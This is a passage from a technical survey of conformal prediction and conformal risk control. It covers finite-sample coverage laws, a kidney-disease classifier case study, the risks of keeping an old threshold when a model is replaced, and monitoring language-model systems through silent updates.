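With 100 settings and B = 1, the possible excess D is 0.18 for 99 calibration cases, 0.056 for 1,000 and 0.018 for 10,000. To get back to a risk of α, the user can run the rule at the lower target α − D, provided the last setting also meets that target. This is impossible with 99 cases and α = 0.1, because α − D is negative.

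The excess grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings, so doubling a grid increases it little. A tighter proof could not remove it, because for every sufficiently large n, Aldirawi and colleagues construct data for which the same rule exceeds the target by at least a constant times √(ln m / n), as long as ln m is no larger than n. A different way of choosing λ might give a smaller excess.

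They also tried the correction on an object detector, with a loss that penalizes both missed objects and long lists of detections. They used 2,500 calibration images, 200 settings and a target of 0.33. The ordinary rule exceeded the target on the test images in about 48% of random splits, and the corrected rule in about 1%. The 48% is consistent with the ordinary rule's guarantee, which covers only the average risk. If that average is close to the target, about half the splits should land above it. The correction increased the average number of detections from 5.1 to 8.7, compared with 12.6 for the monotone version of the loss. The exact guarantee probably does not apply to this experiment, because the last setting had an average loss of about 0.32, above the corrected target of about 0.29.

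#### Stability in place of monotonicity

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, examines how much a method's choice of setting depends on any single case. Each of the n + 1 cases is left out in turn, the method chooses a setting from the other n, and the loss is computed on the case left out. The method is β-stable if the average of these losses is, in expectation, at most β higher than the average loss under a reference method that chooses one setting from all n + 1 cases.

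The theorem follows quickly. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of those left out, so the expected value of the first average equals the risk of the method in use. If the reference method's risk is at most α − β, the method in use therefore has a risk of at most α. Monotone losses give β = 0, which recovers the original guarantee.

For other losses β can depend on the predictor. Angelopoulos works this out for a classifier that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and should be wrong in at most a share α of its answers. Sort the cases by confidence and let K be the largest number of places by which the threshold moves when one case drops out. Then

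β = 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1).

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, that is 1.8 percentage points for each place the threshold moves on average. The threshold moves far when the cumulative error rate, taken in order of confidence, stays close to α, because adding or removing one case can then push the rate across α at many different points. If the predictor ranks its errors well, the rate crosses α once and moves away, so K stays small.

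A better-ranked predictor can therefore have a tighter guarantee here, which never happens with coverage. A hospital that replaces such a classifier has to re-estimate β as well as recompute the threshold. Angelopoulos suggests estimating K by resampling the calibration data, so the final bound is only as reliable as that estimate.

### Targets that no threshold can reach

The third condition on the loss is that the most cautious setting is safe. It is easy to overlook because a classifier that can return every label meets it automatically. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to controllers written from plain-language requirements, states explicitly that the loss at the most cautious setting must be at most α for every case. If no setting passes, conformal risk control uses the most cautious one, even if it is unsafe. Learn then Test certifies nothing in that situation,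 which at least alerts the user.

Language models often violate the condition because they cannot list every possible answer. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies sets built from a fixed number of sampled answers to each question. If none of the samples is correct, no threshold can put a correct answer into the set. Suppose this happens for 15 of n = 99 calibration questions. Li and colleagues divide the 15 failures by n + 1 and give 15% as the lowest achievable target. Their selection rule also adds 1/(n + 1) for the new question, so in practice no setting meets a target below 16%. Only sampling more answers per question or using a better model can lower this limit.

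A system that may decline to answer always has a safe setting, which is to decline everything. It can then meet its target and be of no use. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how much such a system has to decline. Let μ be its average loss if it answered every question, with losses between 0 and 1, and let p be the share of questions it does answer. The answered questions contribute at most αp to μ, and the rest contribute at most 1 − p. So μ ≤ αp + 1 − p, which rearranges to

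share declined = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

One of Kotte's tasks is to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. A model with 3 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.42, and one with 72 billion had 0.24. At a target of 10%, the smaller model has to decline at least 35.6% of the inputs and the larger one at least 15.6%. These minimums apply to any conformal method, however much calibration data it uses.

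These figures are minimums, which a system reaches only if its confidence score perfectly separates bad answers from good ones. If the score carries no information, the only valid policy is to decline everything. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, at targets of 20% or less. Between 51 and 80 of them received a certificate, depending on the confidence bound. The models were open-weight ones from 2024 and 2025, and current models would make fewer errors and so have lower minimums. The formula would still apply to them, so before calibrating anything, the hospital can measure μ on held-out cases and calculate how much the system would have to decline at the least.

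### The labels define the loss

The procedure bounds the loss as computed from the calibration labels. If a doctor outlined the tumours badly, the bound limits disagreement with those bad outlines. This matters more as labelling is automated. In *Taming Variability* (2025), a language model acting as judge can grade each calibration answer from 0 to 100, and the loss is 1 − grade/100. The guarantee then applies to the loss computed from the judge's grades, and extends to the true loss only as far as those grades are accurate.

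*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies the method to the judge. It uses a human-labelled calibration set to find an uncertainty threshold that limits the judge's error rate among the verdicts it gives. When the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web, and if it is still too uncertain, it passes the case to a person. Human labels are needed only for the calibration set.

Machine labels can also invalidate the comparison between two predictors. Suppose the judge never rejects a correct answer but accepts one in ten of a simple predictor's wrong answers. If the judged error rate is 10%, the real one is about 11%. A stronger predictor's mistakes may be more plausible, and the judge might accept four in ten of them. After the hospital recomputes the threshold with the same judge, the judged error rate is again 10%, but the real one is nearly 17%.

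## How far one calibration sample can miss the target

Even with perfect labels, the coverage from the hospital's single calibration set will be somewhat above or below the 90% promised on average. For split conformal prediction with independent data, this coverage has a known distribution that is the same for every predictor.

### The Beta law

Suppose that the calibration patients and all future patients are independent draws from one distribution, and that no two scores tie. Let F(t) be the probability that the score of a new patient's true disease is at most t, which is the coverage of a threshold t. The hospital's threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, so its calibration-conditional coverage is the value of F at that score. The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues has three steps.

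1. Replace each calibration score Sᵢ by Uᵢ = F(Sᵢ), the share of future patients who score no higher.
2. Each Uᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever F looks like. A patient has a 30% chance of being among the lowest-scoring 30%, for example.
3. F preserves the order of the scores, so the coverage is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. This has the distribution Beta(k, n+1−k).

The predictor determines F, but F drops out at the second step. The mean and variance of the coverage depend only on n and k:

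mean = k / (n+1), variance = k(n+1−k) / ((n+1)²(n+2)).

The mean is the marginal coverage from the rank argument. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the usual guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail of the distribution determines how often a bad calibration sample occurs. For α = 0.1 the law gives these values:

| Calibration patients | Rank of threshold | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Level that coverage exceeds with 90% probability |
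|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | 90.2% | 3.8 points | 85.1% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 86.2% |
| 500 | 451 | 90.0% | 1.3 points | 88.3% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | 88.8% |

Halving the spread in coverage takes about four times as many calibration patients. Tied scores can only shift the coverage distribution upward. Independence matters more than the absence of ties, because exchangeability alone does not ensure that the quantiles of the calibration scores are close to the true ones. This distribution also does not apply to full conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which full conformal prediction has the promised marginal coverage, but with probability close to α, the data set drawn gives zero coverage on future cases.

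A large data set can still leave few labels for each threshold. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who want a separate error margin for each region of an aircraft, but their costly data are sparse in some regions. Likewise, if the hospital split its 500 patients equally among five wards and gave each ward its own threshold, the spread in each ward would be 3.0 points instead of 1.3.

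### Certificates for one system

The last column of the table already gives a single deployed system the kind of guarantee that Bates and colleagues give for general risks. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, calls it a calibration-conditional certificate: with confidence at least 1−δ, the error rate is at most ε. If r = n−k calibration scores lie above the threshold, the exact value of δ is a binomial probability:

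δ = Σᵢ₌₀ʳ C(n, i) εⁱ (1−ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i patients from n. The sum is the chance that at most r of the calibration patients come from the highest-scoring share ε of the population, which makes the threshold too low. With 60 patients, r = 5 and ε = 0.15, δ is 9.7%, so the hospital can be 90.3% confident that its sets miss at most 15% of future patients.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose a guarantee of this form for small calibration sets. The Small-Sample Beta Correction in *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) instead fixes the minimum coverage and raises the threshold until the certificate holds. To be 90% confident of at least 90% coverage, a hospital with 60 patients has to use the 58th smallest score instead of the 55th, which raises average coverage to 95.1% and makes the sets larger. With 1,000 patients, it has to use the 913th score instead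 of the 901st, and average coverage rises only to 91.2%. With fewer than 22 patients, even the highest score does not give that confidence.

These numbers do not depend on the predictor, so a new predictor with a recomputed threshold gets the same certificate. But the confidence applies to one predictor at a time, and the chances of failure add up over a series of replacements.

*A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives bounds that are simpler but looser than the exact law. Under the first, which Duchi credits to Vovk, coverage falls short of 1−α by at most the Hoeffding margin used above for general risks, with confidence at least 1−δ. The second bound's margin also depends on α. For large n it is close to √(2α(1−α) ln(1/δ) / n), which is smaller when α is small. With 1,000 patients and α = δ = 0.1, the first bound allows a shortfall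 of 3.4 points and the full second bound allows 2.4. With 60 patients, the second is slightly worse than the first, at 14.9 points against 13.9. The exact law gives 1.3 points for the same threshold with 1,000 patients, so there is little reason to use either bound for a single threshold.

Duchi's approach is more useful when the threshold varies with the input, so that the Beta law no longer applies directly. Suppose the hospital fits a threshold that depends on d patient characteristics. With high probability, coverage in every group defined by those characteristics then falls short by at most a constant times

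√( (α(1−α)/p) · (d ln n / n) ),

where p is the group's share of all patients. A group that makes up 1% of patients therefore has a bound ten times as loose as the one for the whole population.

### A kidney-disease predictor with 80% coverage

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease, using the records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India. The study used 279 records for training, 60 for calibration and 61 for testing. The conformal score was LAC, and the target coverage was 90%. The last column of the table shows coverage for patients from a second hospital, in Boston.

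| Classifier | Accuracy, Vellore | Patients covered, Vellore | Average set size, Vellore | Coverage, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.0% | 49 of 61 (80.3%) | 1.07 | 23.7% |
| Random forest | 100% | 59 of 61 (96.7%) | 0.97 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost | 98.4% | 59 of 61 (96.7%) | 0.97 | 22.7% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 56 of 61 (91.8%) | 0.92 | 21.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 60 of 61 (98.4%) | 1.00 | 24.7% |

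Coverage does not measure accuracy here. The support vector machine classified every test patient correctly, but five of its prediction sets were empty and so missed the correct label.

Logistic regression was the only classifier whose coverage fell below the target in Vellore. It also had by far the worst confidence calibration, with an ECE of 34.5% on the test patients, compared with 1.9% for XGBoost. Eniolade describes logistic regression's low coverage as "consistent with its miscalibrated probabilities undermining the conformity scores".

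If the patients are exchangeable, miscalibration cannot explain the result of 80%, because it does not make that result any more likely. The study's small samples are a better explanation.

#### How unusual is 49 out of 61?

Boman (2026) stresses in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* that finite samples matter in two ways. The calibration set determines the system's true coverage, and the test set gives only a noisy estimate of it. The number of covered test patients has a beta-binomial distribution. Marques (2023) gives an exact formula for it in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, which requires only exchangeability. With 60 calibration and 61 test patients, the standard deviation of observed coverage is 5.3 percentage points.

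Eniolade does not calculate how likely the result was, but it takes only a ranking. The threshold is the 55th smallest of 60 calibration scores, or the sixth largest. Rank all 121 calibration and test patients from the highest score to the lowest. The sets miss 12 or more test patients exactly when at least 12 of the top 17 are test patients, since that leaves room for at most five calibration patients above the twelfth. Under exchangeability, any 17 of the 121 patients are equally likely to be the top 17, so

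P(49 or fewer covered) = Σⱼ₌₁₂¹⁷ C(61, j) · C(60, 17−j) / C(121, 17) ≈ 0.062.

Any valid predictor without ties thus has a 6% chance of covering 49 or fewer. Eniolade tried five predictors. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one would do this badly would be 27%. The results are not independent, because the predictors share the same patients, but the chance cannot exceed 31%. I would not look for a special cause behind such a result.

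The 6% is approximate, because Eniolade split the patients so that each part had nearly the same share of people with kidney disease. If the highest calibration scores all belonged to healthy patients, as the test results suggest, the same ranking argument within that group gives 3% or 4%. The result is then somewhat more surprising, but it is still no evidence against the probabilities.

An error in the procedure is another possibility. The study describes the score as one minus the probability of the most likely class, whereas LAC uses the probability of the true class. Calibrating on the most likely class would break the guarantee, but the software appears not to have done this. Four of the logistic regression sets contained both answers, which requires a threshold of at least 0.5, and with two classes the most likely one never scores above 0.5.

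To check a program without new patients, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend storing the scores, splitting them at random into calibration and test sets at least 100 times, and averaging the coverage. Over all possible splits of these 121 patients, the average is exactly 55/61, or 90.2%, for every predictor whose scores have no ties. A correct program should come close to that for logistic regression too, so a program whose average is not close to 90.2% has a bug.

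#### Who was missed, and what to expect next

The poor probabilities did affect which patients the sets missed. Logistic regression correctly classified all 38 patients with kidney disease but only 9 of the 23 without it. Two of the 14 misclassified patients had sets containing both answers. The other 12 had sets containing only "disease", and these were the only misses. Coverage was therefore 100% for patients with the disease and 48% for those without it, a difference the marginal guarantee allows.

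The low result also gives some information about the particular threshold that Eniolade computed. A step in Marques's proof gives the probability that the system covers the next patient from the same population, once one knows that it covered 49 of the last 61:

(55 + 49) / (60 + 61 + 1) = 85.2%.

This lies between the 90.2% expected beforehand and the 80.3% observed. A user of this system should therefore expect somewhat less than 90%, but recomputing the threshold with more patients would fix that without changing the probabilities.

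#### The second hospital

Eniolade then applied the five systems to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, without changing the thresholds. Coverage fell to between 21% and 25%. Sampling luck cannot explain this, since the results are more than 13 standard deviations below the target, where one standard deviation is 4.8 points for 60 calibration and 97 test patients.

Here the patients were not exchangeable with the calibration set. Only 23.7% had kidney disease, compared with 62.5% in Vellore. Seven of the 24 input variables were missing, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Vellore training data. The classifiers were no longer much better than chance at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Logistic regression's prediction sets each contained exactly one label, and 23.7% of them contained the correct one, the same coverage that would result from labelling every patient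 sick.

The experiment illustrates a failure that more calibration patients from Vellore would not have prevented. Its figures do not estimate how the classifiers would perform in a real deployment, because Eniolade took these patients from a small demonstration data set and presents the experiment as a stress test.

### Comparing two predictors by their coverage

When each predictor has its own recomputed threshold, their expected coverage is identical apart from ties, so a difference in observed coverage is a poor reason to prefer one of them. Boman argues that only chance or a faulty implementation can cause a deviation from the target, and so leaves coverage out of the comparison of scores. I would still report coverage, because a large shortfall can reveal a bug or, as in Boston, a change in the data.

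The shortfall that chance can plausibly explain shrinks as the number of labels grows. With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test patients, the standard deviation of observed coverage is 1.3 points instead of 5.3. A result of 80.3% would then be more than seven standard deviations below the target, too far to be plausibly explained by chance.

Marques calculates how many patients the calibration set alone needs to keep a system's true coverage close to 90%, with at least 90% probability. The set needs 90 patients to keep coverage within 5 percentage points, 2,429 to keep it within 1 point and 9,733 to keep it within half a point. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 for most purposes, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

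A hospital may also want to know which of two finished systems covers more of its future patients. Their realized thresholds can differ in quality even though the method treats both predictors alike. The test patients must be new, and both systems should process the same ones. Only patients covered by exactly one system help to tell the two apart. If these make up 10% of all patients, the hospital needs about 2,000 labelled test patients for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point difference in coverage at the 5% significance level, and about 7,800 for a 1-point difference. Even then, the predictor with the better result may just have the luckier threshold, and recomputing both thresholds on other patients could reverse the order.

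Set size is the more useful comparison, but it also depends on chance. A threshold that happens to be too low gives smaller sets and lower coverage, so a predictor can look efficient on a single split only because its sets miss too many patients. Averaging set sizes over many random splits largely removes this advantage and requires no extra labels.

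## Replacing the predictor and keeping the threshold

Every guarantee so far assumes that each predictor has its own threshold. If the hospital installs the new network but keeps the old threshold, the rank argument fails because one function produced the calibration scores and another produces the new patient's score. Coverage then depends on how the two predictors' scores compare, which higher accuracy alone does not determine.

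### A more accurate predictor with lower coverage

Suppose the target coverage is 90% and the old classifier's LAC threshold is 0.8, so the prediction set includes every disease with a probability of at least 0.2. Out of 1,000 patients, the old classifier ranks the true disease first for 750. For another 150, it ranks the true disease lower but still gives it at least 0.2, so coverage is 90%.

The new network ranks the true disease first for 850 patients. With four diseases, the top-ranked one has a probability of at least 0.25, so it always passes the old threshold. But the network is overconfident. When it is wrong, it usually puts nearly all the probability on the wrong disease, and the true disease gets 0.2 or more in only 30 of the 150 errors.

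| Patients, out of 1,000 | Old classifier | New network |
|---|---|---|
| True disease ranked first | 750 | 850 |
| Ranked lower, probability at least 0.2 | 150 | 30 |
| Ranked lower, probability below 0.2 | 100 | 120 |
| Coverage at the old threshold | 90% | 88% |

The network makes 100 fewer errors than the classifier, yet its sets miss 20 more patients. If a is the accuracy and r the share of errors for which the set still contains the true disease, coverage is

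a + (1 − a) · r.

The old classifier had r = 60% and the network has r = 20%. At 85% accuracy, the network would need an r of at least one third, or 50 of its 150 errors. Here, 90% accuracy would be enough whatever the value of r, but only because the cut-off of 0.2 is below one quarter, the lowest probability the top label can have. With 1,000 possible labels, the top label can have a probability below 0.2, so the set can leave it out even when it is correct.

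Recomputing the threshold would restore 90% coverage by lowering the probability cut-off until the sets include the true disease for about 20 of the 120 missed patients. The sets would also become larger.

Overconfidence can cause such a loss without any change in accuracy. The patient in the first table has probabilities of 0.60 for B, 0.25 for D, 0.10 for A and 0.05 for C. Halving the network's temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives 0.83, 0.14, 0.02 and 0.01. The order is the same, but D is now below the 0.2 threshold and drops out of the set.

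Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how much such settings affect coverage. They ran eight open language models with up to about 7 billion parameters at four temperatures and three levels of numerical precision. Lowering the precision, known as quantization, saves memory. They chose 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5 as the setting for use, then tried thresholds from all twelve settings, keeping the questions and trained weights the same. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, coverage averaged 90.2% when the threshold came from the same setting. It averaged 63.9% with thresholds from the other eleven settings, and 50.8% with the worst of them.

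Mismatched thresholds sometimes lowered coverage and sometimes raised it. On DBpedia-14, a task of sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, average coverage with mismatched thresholds ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that would let a user predict the size of the error.

### When the old threshold still works

Write q for the old threshold. Let F_old(t) be the share of future patients whose true disease scores at most t under the old predictor, and F_new(t) the same share under the new one. The new predictor's coverage at the old threshold is F_new(q). So that threshold is valid for the new predictor exactly when

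P(new score of the true disease > q) ≤ α.

The coverage guarantee still holds if the new scores are stochastically no larger than the old ones, meaning F_new(t) ≥ F_old(t) at every t. Whatever threshold the old calibration sample produced, the new predictor then covers at least as many patients as the old one. The old coverage averages at least 1 − α over calibration samples, so the new coverage does too. Some patients' scores can rise, as long as enough others fall to preserve the inequality at every t.

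The overconfident network violates this condition, although most of its scores are better. It might give the true disease a probability of at least one half for 840 patients, compared with 650 under the old classifier, so F_new is well above F_old at a score of 0.5. But at a score of 0.8, F_new is below F_old. Accuracy mostly reflects the low scores, where the predictor is right, while a threshold for 90% coverage lies among the highest scores, where many of the errors are.

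If neither distribution dominates, the difference between them still limits the damage. Let D be the largest value of F_old(t) − F_new(t) over all t. Then

F_new(q) ≥ F_old(q) − D,

and average coverage is at least 1 − α − D. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two distributions in either direction, can take the place of D. *Continual Calibration* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to language models that developers fine-tune on one task after another. An old threshold could fail badly there while the same model recovered with a fresh one, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance accounted for most of the variation in lost coverage.

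It helps less to know that the two predictors give similar scores to each patient. *Conformal Unlearning* (2025) uses Markov's inequality for this case. If the two scores of the true answer differ by c on average, then for any ε > 0

F_new(q) ≥ F_old(q − ε) − c/ε.

With c = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the last term alone is 10 percentage points. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the few patients whose scores change a lot are the ones who cross the threshold.

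#### Why the check needs labels

All of these quantities involve the score of the true disease, so the hospital cannot calculate them without labels. It can still see the network's probabilities and the size of its sets, but in the example both would look like an improvement because the probabilities would be more decisive and the sets smaller.

Unlabelled patients do give a crude upper bound on the loss of coverage. A patient whose disease was in the old set can be missed by the new one only if the new set drops a disease, so coverage falls by at most the share of patients whose set loses a disease. In practice this share can be far too large to be useful. *Coverage Hides Churn* (2026) examines image classifiers whose list of possible labels grows over time. In five settings that kept the old threshold, coverage of the old classes moved by at most one percentage point, but at least one decision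 about an old label changed on 60% to 67% of the images. Recomputing the threshold did not prevent these changes. Software that acts on individual labels may therefore behave differently after an update even when coverage is intact.

With labelled patients, the hospital can count how often the old threshold misses under the new network. But it needs about 1,500 of them for an 80% chance of telling a 12% miss rate from a 10% one at the 5% significance level. About 500 would be enough to compute a new threshold as precisely as the original, so a hospital with enough labels for the check might as well recompute.

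The labels also have to be ones the new network was not trained on. If its developers trained it on the old calibration patients, it will give their true diseases unusually low scores, and the old threshold will look safer than it is.

### A bound from the predictors' training error

Assumptions about how good the two predictors are can take the place of labels. In *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, Dubey and Huo (2026) use such assumptions to derive a bound for a language model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. An answer's score is the negative logarithm of its probability. They compare each model with an oracle, an imaginary model that gives the true probabilities.

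Let K be the model's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the oracle, which uses the true probabilities. K equals the model's average log-loss minus the oracle's.

1. The model and the oracle disagree about including the true answer only if q lies between their two scores. If the density of the oracle's score never exceeds f, whatever the difference between the two scores, this has a probability of at most f times the average size of that difference.
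2. The average size of the difference is at most K + √(2K).

The coverage of the model at any threshold chosen independently of the new question is therefore within

ε = f · (K + √(2K))

of the oracle's coverage at the same threshold. Applying this once to the old model and once to the new one removes the oracle from the comparison, and the new model's coverage at the old threshold is at least 1 − α − ε_old − ε_new.

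Because of the square root, this guarantee is weak unless both models are nearly perfect. With f = 1 and K = 0.001 for each model, ε is 4.6 percentage points, and the guarantee for a 90% target is only 80.9%. With K = 0.01, the guarantee drops to 59.7%.

The density assumption fails when every question has one definite answer, as exam questions usually do. The oracle then gives that answer a probability of 1 and a score of 0, so all the scores fall on a single point and no finite f exists. Users can also seldom calculate K, because it depends on the true probabilities.

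Dubey and Huo tested the bound on 480 small simulated models that satisfied its assumptions. When they reused one model's threshold for the others, average coverage stayed within 3 percentage points of the 90% target and was always above the guaranteed minimum. The bound does not apply to the score they used in their experiments with real language models, which averages over the words of an answer.

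### Select, calibrate, certify, deploy

In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) avoid transferring thresholds in systems that change repeatedly. Their system answers questions from documents held by several organisations. Each organisation's computer uses the same language model to score a shared list of candidate answers against that organisation's documents. A central hub averages the scores and returns every candidate below the threshold. The operator may replace the model, the search method, the documents or the threshold at any time, but must follow the same order each time.

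1. Select the new configuration, using anything observed so far.
2. Calibrate it on fresh labelled questions, drawn only after the selection.
3. Certify it, using the Beta law from the previous section to turn the threshold into an upper bound on the miss rate. Dubey and Huo call this bound the allowance.
4. Deploy it, with the threshold and the allowance fixed before the next question arrives.

For a target of 10%, 100 calibration questions and a 1.25% chance of a wrong certificate, the allowance is 17.5%.

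Dubey and Huo list "calibrate-then-replace" among the moves that break the guarantee. It means installing a new model but keeping the threshold computed for the old one.

#### One error budget for all replacements

If an operator issues 100 independent certificates, each with a 5% error level, the chance that at least one is wrong is 99.4%. Dubey and Huo instead set one error budget for the system's whole lifetime and count every calibration attempt against it, including discarded ones. Otherwise, an operator could keep recalibrating until a lucky sample produced an attractive result.

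If the number of attempts is capped at 100, each gets a hundredth of the budget. If there is no cap, attempt number r can get a share of 6/(π²r²), because these shares add up to 1 over infinitely many attempts. The guarantee is equally strong after every replacement, but a smaller share means a higher allowance. With 100 calibration questions, the allowance is about 15% at an error level of 5% and about 22% at 0.05%. An operator who expects many updates therefore needs larger calibration sets.

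#### The betting alarm

The operator also wants to know whether a certified system starts to miss too often. An ordinary significance test is valid for one look at the data, and its false-alarm rate rises if the operator repeats it after every question. Dubey and Huo use a betting scheme that remains valid for any number of looks.

An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets before each question that the system misses more often than its allowance b. If the stake is λ, between 0 and 1/b, the wealth after question t is

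Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ · (1 + λ · (Mₜ − b)),

where Mₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With b = 0.175 and λ = 1, a miss multiplies the wealth by 1.825 and a covered answer multiplies it by 0.825. If the miss rate is exactly 17.5%, the average factor is 1, so the gambler can expect no profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth in such a game ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. An operator who sounds the alarm at 40 thus has at most a 2.5% risk of a false alarm, however long the system runs. If the true miss rate is 30%, the wealth typically reaches 40 after about 80 questions.

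The gambler's wealth carries over from one configuration to the next. Resetting it to 1 after each replacement would give the gambler a new chance of a lucky run, although the operator may do this if they split the 2.5% among the resets. Certificates can also be wrong, so the total risk of a false alarm is the sum of the two budgets, for example 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%.

The alarm responds only to misses, not to other changes in the scores. This matters because a new model may put its scores on a different scale without missing more answers. In simulations that altered the scores but left every miss unchanged, the alarm went off in 0.3% of runs, while a standard test for changes in the score distribution went off in up to 96.9%.

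The alarm can be slow when the miss rate is only slightly above the allowance. With an allowance of 15.5% and a miss rate 2 points above it, only 31% of simulated runs raised the alarm within 6,000 questions of the change. At 4 points above, 99.6% did, with a median delay of about 3,000 questions. Someone has to establish the correct answer to each question the gambler bets on, so a monitor may need many more labels than the 100 that set the threshold.

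Dubey and Huo also replayed scores from the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU-Pro. After 500 questions, they switched to questions from a single subject. The alarm went off in all 210 runs where a separate audit had found the miss rate above the allowance, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change. The answer sets were not very informative, since they contained an average of 8.6 of the ten options when the questions did not change.

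### A measured downgrade and a measured upgrade

In another experiment, Dubey and Huo replaced the language model itself. The system used two computers, one with biology texts and one with history texts, and the target miss rate was 10%. They calibrated the old model on one set of 100 labelled questions. They then calibrated the new model on a second set of 100, using either the new model's scores or the old model's. They ran each case 200 times.

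| Replacement | Miss rate before | After, threshold from the new model's scores | After, threshold from the old model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downgrade, 1.5 to 0.5 billion parameters | 8.9% | 8.9% | 15.4% |
| Upgrade, 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters | 11.9% | 7.5% | 5.4% |

The main result, 8.9% against 15.4%, comes from replacing the larger model with the smaller one. The smaller model gives true answers less probability, so its scores are higher. Its own threshold averaged 5.58, compared with 4.92 for the larger model. With the larger model's threshold, the smaller model's prediction sets therefore left out too many correct answers.

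For the upgrade, the old threshold was too loose rather than too strict. The larger model missed only 5.4% of the answers, well below the target, but its sets were larger than necessary. One would expect this when the better model's true-answer scores are lower near the threshold, as in the sufficient condition above. Dubey and Huo warn that nothing controls this margin and that it is "no evidence of safety". Both models belong to the same family. A replacement from another developer, or a version that later training has made more confident, could behave like the network in the constructed example.

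The drop from 11.9% to 7.5% is weak evidence that the larger model misses less, because each rate also depends on the 100 questions that set the threshold. With its own scores, the smaller model missed 11.9% when calibrated on the first set of questions and 8.9% when calibrated on the second. That difference is unremarkable, since the standard deviation for 100 calibration examples is 3 points. The comparison between the two right-hand columns is more reliable, because both thresholds in a row come from the same questions. But Dubey and Huo give no margin of error for it, because they kept only the averages of the 200 runs, and those runs drew on fixed pools of questions.

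The alarm did not go off for the bad downgrade in any of the 200 runs, because the miss rate of 15.4% was above the target but below the allowance of 17.5%. With 1,000 calibration questions instead of 100, the allowance would be about 12%, and the miss rate would exceed it. With 100 questions, only the order of the steps protected the target.

A second pair, GPT-2 and its smaller version DistilGPT-2, showed a much weaker effect. After a downgrade to DistilGPT-2, the miss rate was 13.1% with a threshold set from the new model's scores and 13.7% with one set from the old model's. Dubey and Huo suggest that the two models' scores are on more similar scales. The harm from keeping an old threshold therefore depends on the particular pair of models and cannot be predicted from the number of parameters alone.

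### Updates that the user does not see

Unlike the hospital in the example, users of a hosted language model may not know that the predictor has changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects a deployed system's behaviour without corresponding public disclosure. The provider may have trained the model further or quantized it, or may have kept the same weights and changed a safety filter or the rule that decides which model receives a request. Whether the weights changed doesn't matter for a conformal threshold, since any of these updates can change the scores.

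*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured five version updates of hosted models that grade essays. All five updates changed how strictly the model grades, as the study had predicted. Agreement with other ratings, which the study had predicted would stay about the same, clearly rose in two cases and fell in two, and the fifth was inconclusive. The changes had no consistent direction, even between successive versions of one model. A user therefore cannot assume that the next update will affect the threshold the way the last one did.

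A user can also replace the predictor without noticing, by rewriting the prompt. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) computed a threshold with a standard prompt and tested it on two other prompts, with a target risk of 10%. With a more formal wording, the risk was 7.8% and recomputing the threshold changed nothing. When the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, the old threshold no longer met the target. Recomputing it lowered the risk to 6.7%, but the system then answered only 36% of the questions.

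Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, describe a system that flags suspicious emails using scores from a model such as GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, and limits the share of legitimate emails that it flags. After any update to the scoring model, they recommend freezing the new version, using it to score freshly collected legitimate emails, and recomputing the ranks before putting the system back into use. The emails should be fresh because a customer of a hosted model can rarely verify that the old ones were not used in building the new version.

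In their results, Claude Sonnet 4 returned only 11 different values when asked for a probability, and GPT-4o returned only 10. With so few values, a slight change in how a model rounds its answers could move many emails across the threshold at once.

Before users can recompute anything, they have to notice the update. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language-model systems, recommends testing each version on a permanent set of requests as well as on a fresh set that differs from it. For each request one records what the system did, for example whether it answered, declined, passed the case to a person or authorised an action. The measure of change is

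D = P(old version's outcome ≠ new version's outcome).

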